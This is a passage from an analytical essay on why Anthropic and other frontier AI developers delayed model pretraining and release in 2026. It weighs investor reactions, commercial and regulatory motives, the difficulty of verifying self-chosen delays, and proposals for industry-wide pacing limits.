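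Holding back a finished model may cost more than starting the next one late. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who wrote during the Fable 5 suspension that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a developer that holds back a finished model for six weeks loses 30 per cent of that time, after paying for all the training. If it delays pretraining instead, it may lose the same six weeks of its lead, but it can use the computers for something else in the meantime. Developers could therefore find a pretraining delay easier to accept than a last-minute test.

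### What investors learned, and when

Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors before it publicly defended the decision. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, the company said it had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. It listed the delay among the risks of buying its shares. NDTV reports that Anthropic also warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

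It began trading on November 19, after selling shares at $83 each. On the morning of the essay, the shares rose by about 7 per cent. This could suggest that investors don't mind a developer slowing down, but there are several other explanations:

- Investors had known about the pretraining delay for five weeks, so the price should already have reflected it.
- The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which meant that funds tracking those indexes had to buy the shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* shows that MSCI had announced this by November 20.
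- The shares were already recovering from a low of $73.85 on November 25, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).
- The essay also contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

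The shares had reached $121.04 by December 3, but Nasdaq announced that day that Anthropic would join another important index. We can therefore infer very little from the price about what investors think of the delay. At most, it shows that announcing the delay did not make the shares collapse.

### Why did they slow down?

The summer's incidents are the simplest explanation for the pauses in August and September, which followed within weeks. They can't explain why Anthropic held back Mythos, because that decision came first. Amodei's denial rules out an incident as the immediate trigger of the November delay, but not the influence of earlier ones. Anthropic may still have valued protection more highly because of them, as OpenAI did when it started paying for more monitoring.

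Askell and colleagues predicted that a comfortable lead would make it easier for a developer to delay. This fits Anthropic, which was ahead when it held back Mythos and again when it postponed pretraining. Money also helped, since thezvi reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. The prediction fits OpenAI less well, because it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within about a week of Opus 5.5's launch, when it had more reason than usual to release something new. Apparently, a developer that is behind will still hold back a model if the model is faulty enough.

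Tech Trenches suspects that Anthropic's warnings have more to do with selling shares. It points out that the company described the delay to investors as a risk before the listing, then described it to the public as responsible leadership eleven days after the listing. The newsletter admits it cannot prove anyone planned this. A company trying only to raise its share price would also have had little reason to delay the model it expected to sell next.

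But the listing may have made caution more valuable for a while. Anthropic's prospectus warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company about to raise $81 billion has a strong selfish reason to avoid such an incident. That motive explains a pause in risky tests better than a delay to pretraining, because a model that had barely begun training was unlikely to cause an incident before November 19.

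Expected regulation could also have mattered, especially after the order against Fable 5. The Democrats' victory in November can't have caused the pretraining delay, because the prospectus had already disclosed the delay by then. Anthropic may have expected the victory, or wanted to influence the laws that would follow, but we can't tell from the dates.

Staff were also asking for a slower pace. After the summer's incidents, over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. According to The State of AI, he considered the company's safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors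 are moving. Competition for staff can therefore favour a delay, even though competition for customers works against it. However, Google DeepMind employees signed the same letter, and no similar pause has been reported there.

The remaining explanation, conviction, is the hardest to test. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including the Mythos delay, its strict biology filters and its dispute with the Pentagon. Calvin listed others that suggested the opposite priority, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power and the withdrawal of the promise to pause. Both lists seem accurate. The company may believe that it should slow down by a few weeks but must stay in front. If so, its convictions would support a short delay and oppose a long one.

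### A delay that outsiders can't check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. This is Tech Trenches' main objection to the November announcement, because Anthropic is the only source for the old date, the new date and the decision about when its safeguards are good enough. The length of the delay is also unclear, since "November to January" could mean anything from five weeks to thirteen, and Anthropic has said only that it is at least six.

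A reader who commented on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. The delay would then be a normal part of its work, presented as something more impressive.

There are some reasons to believe the company. Tech Trenches itself accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another commenter thought an employee would expose the company if it were pretending. Moving over 100 technical staff would also be an expensive way to support a false claim, although outsiders can't easily check the transfers either.

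Amodei's answer to the general problem is embedded evaluators. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that he and Altman promised in September to host them and give them access like an employee's. An evaluator who had seen the training schedule in September could say whether it really changed in November. The essay also suggests that evaluators could judge whether a project counts as safety research or capability research, a distinction the 14-day wait depends on. But Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone check the 14 days or to publish a record of which projects used the new model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

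Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". A delay that a company chooses, measures and ends by itself can still reduce risk, but it does little to reassure competitors. They can't tell whether the company has slowed down, so they have no more reason to slow down themselves.

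### What developers say they would do together

Developers have asked for longer delays than they are willing to adopt alone. Amodei wants Congress to make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's own trial. In his essay, he also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Authorities could block training or release if a developer failed to meet these requirements. He still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

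He made the same distinction in his September essay. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators whatever its rivals did, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that a real slowdown depended on other companies. It would also need an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss it. thezvi reads the prospectus as telling investors the same thing, and adding that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI.

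OpenAI's leaders have also called for common limits, though in less detail. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the employees' letter. On the day Amodei published his November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement saying that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." According to Tech Trenches, the statement did not include a numerical limit, a timetable or an enforcement body.

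These proposals may also serve the companies' own interests. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules only the largest developers can afford would keep newcomers out, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulator. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic wanted less from Congress than it asked for in public. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting to legislators. The bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws, although an Anthropic employee soon said the company would revise that part.

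Still, a sincere developer would probably ask for common limits too. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with a developer that puts the chance of a good outcome at 80 per cent if it builds very powerful AI quickly, and at 60 per cent if somebody else does. If it also has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 per cent.

| What the developer does | Its chance of being first | How safe its own AI must become for the delay to be worthwhile |
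|---|---|---|
| Short delay alone | 45% | Above 82% |
| Long pause alone | 30% | Above 93% |
| Same delay for everyone | 50% | Above 80% |

The chances of being first are invented, but they show how a developer could sincerely choose to delay alone for six weeks and refuse to do so for six months. A short delay is worthwhile if it makes the developer's AI slightly safer, whereas a long one has to remove most of the remaining danger. If all developers wait equally long, any safety improvement is a gain, and rivals' systems may become safer too.

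The weak assumption is that the developer is more careful than its rivals, because each developer estimates that for itself. OpenAI could do the same calculation with itself as the more careful developer and conclude that it is the one that can't risk waiting.
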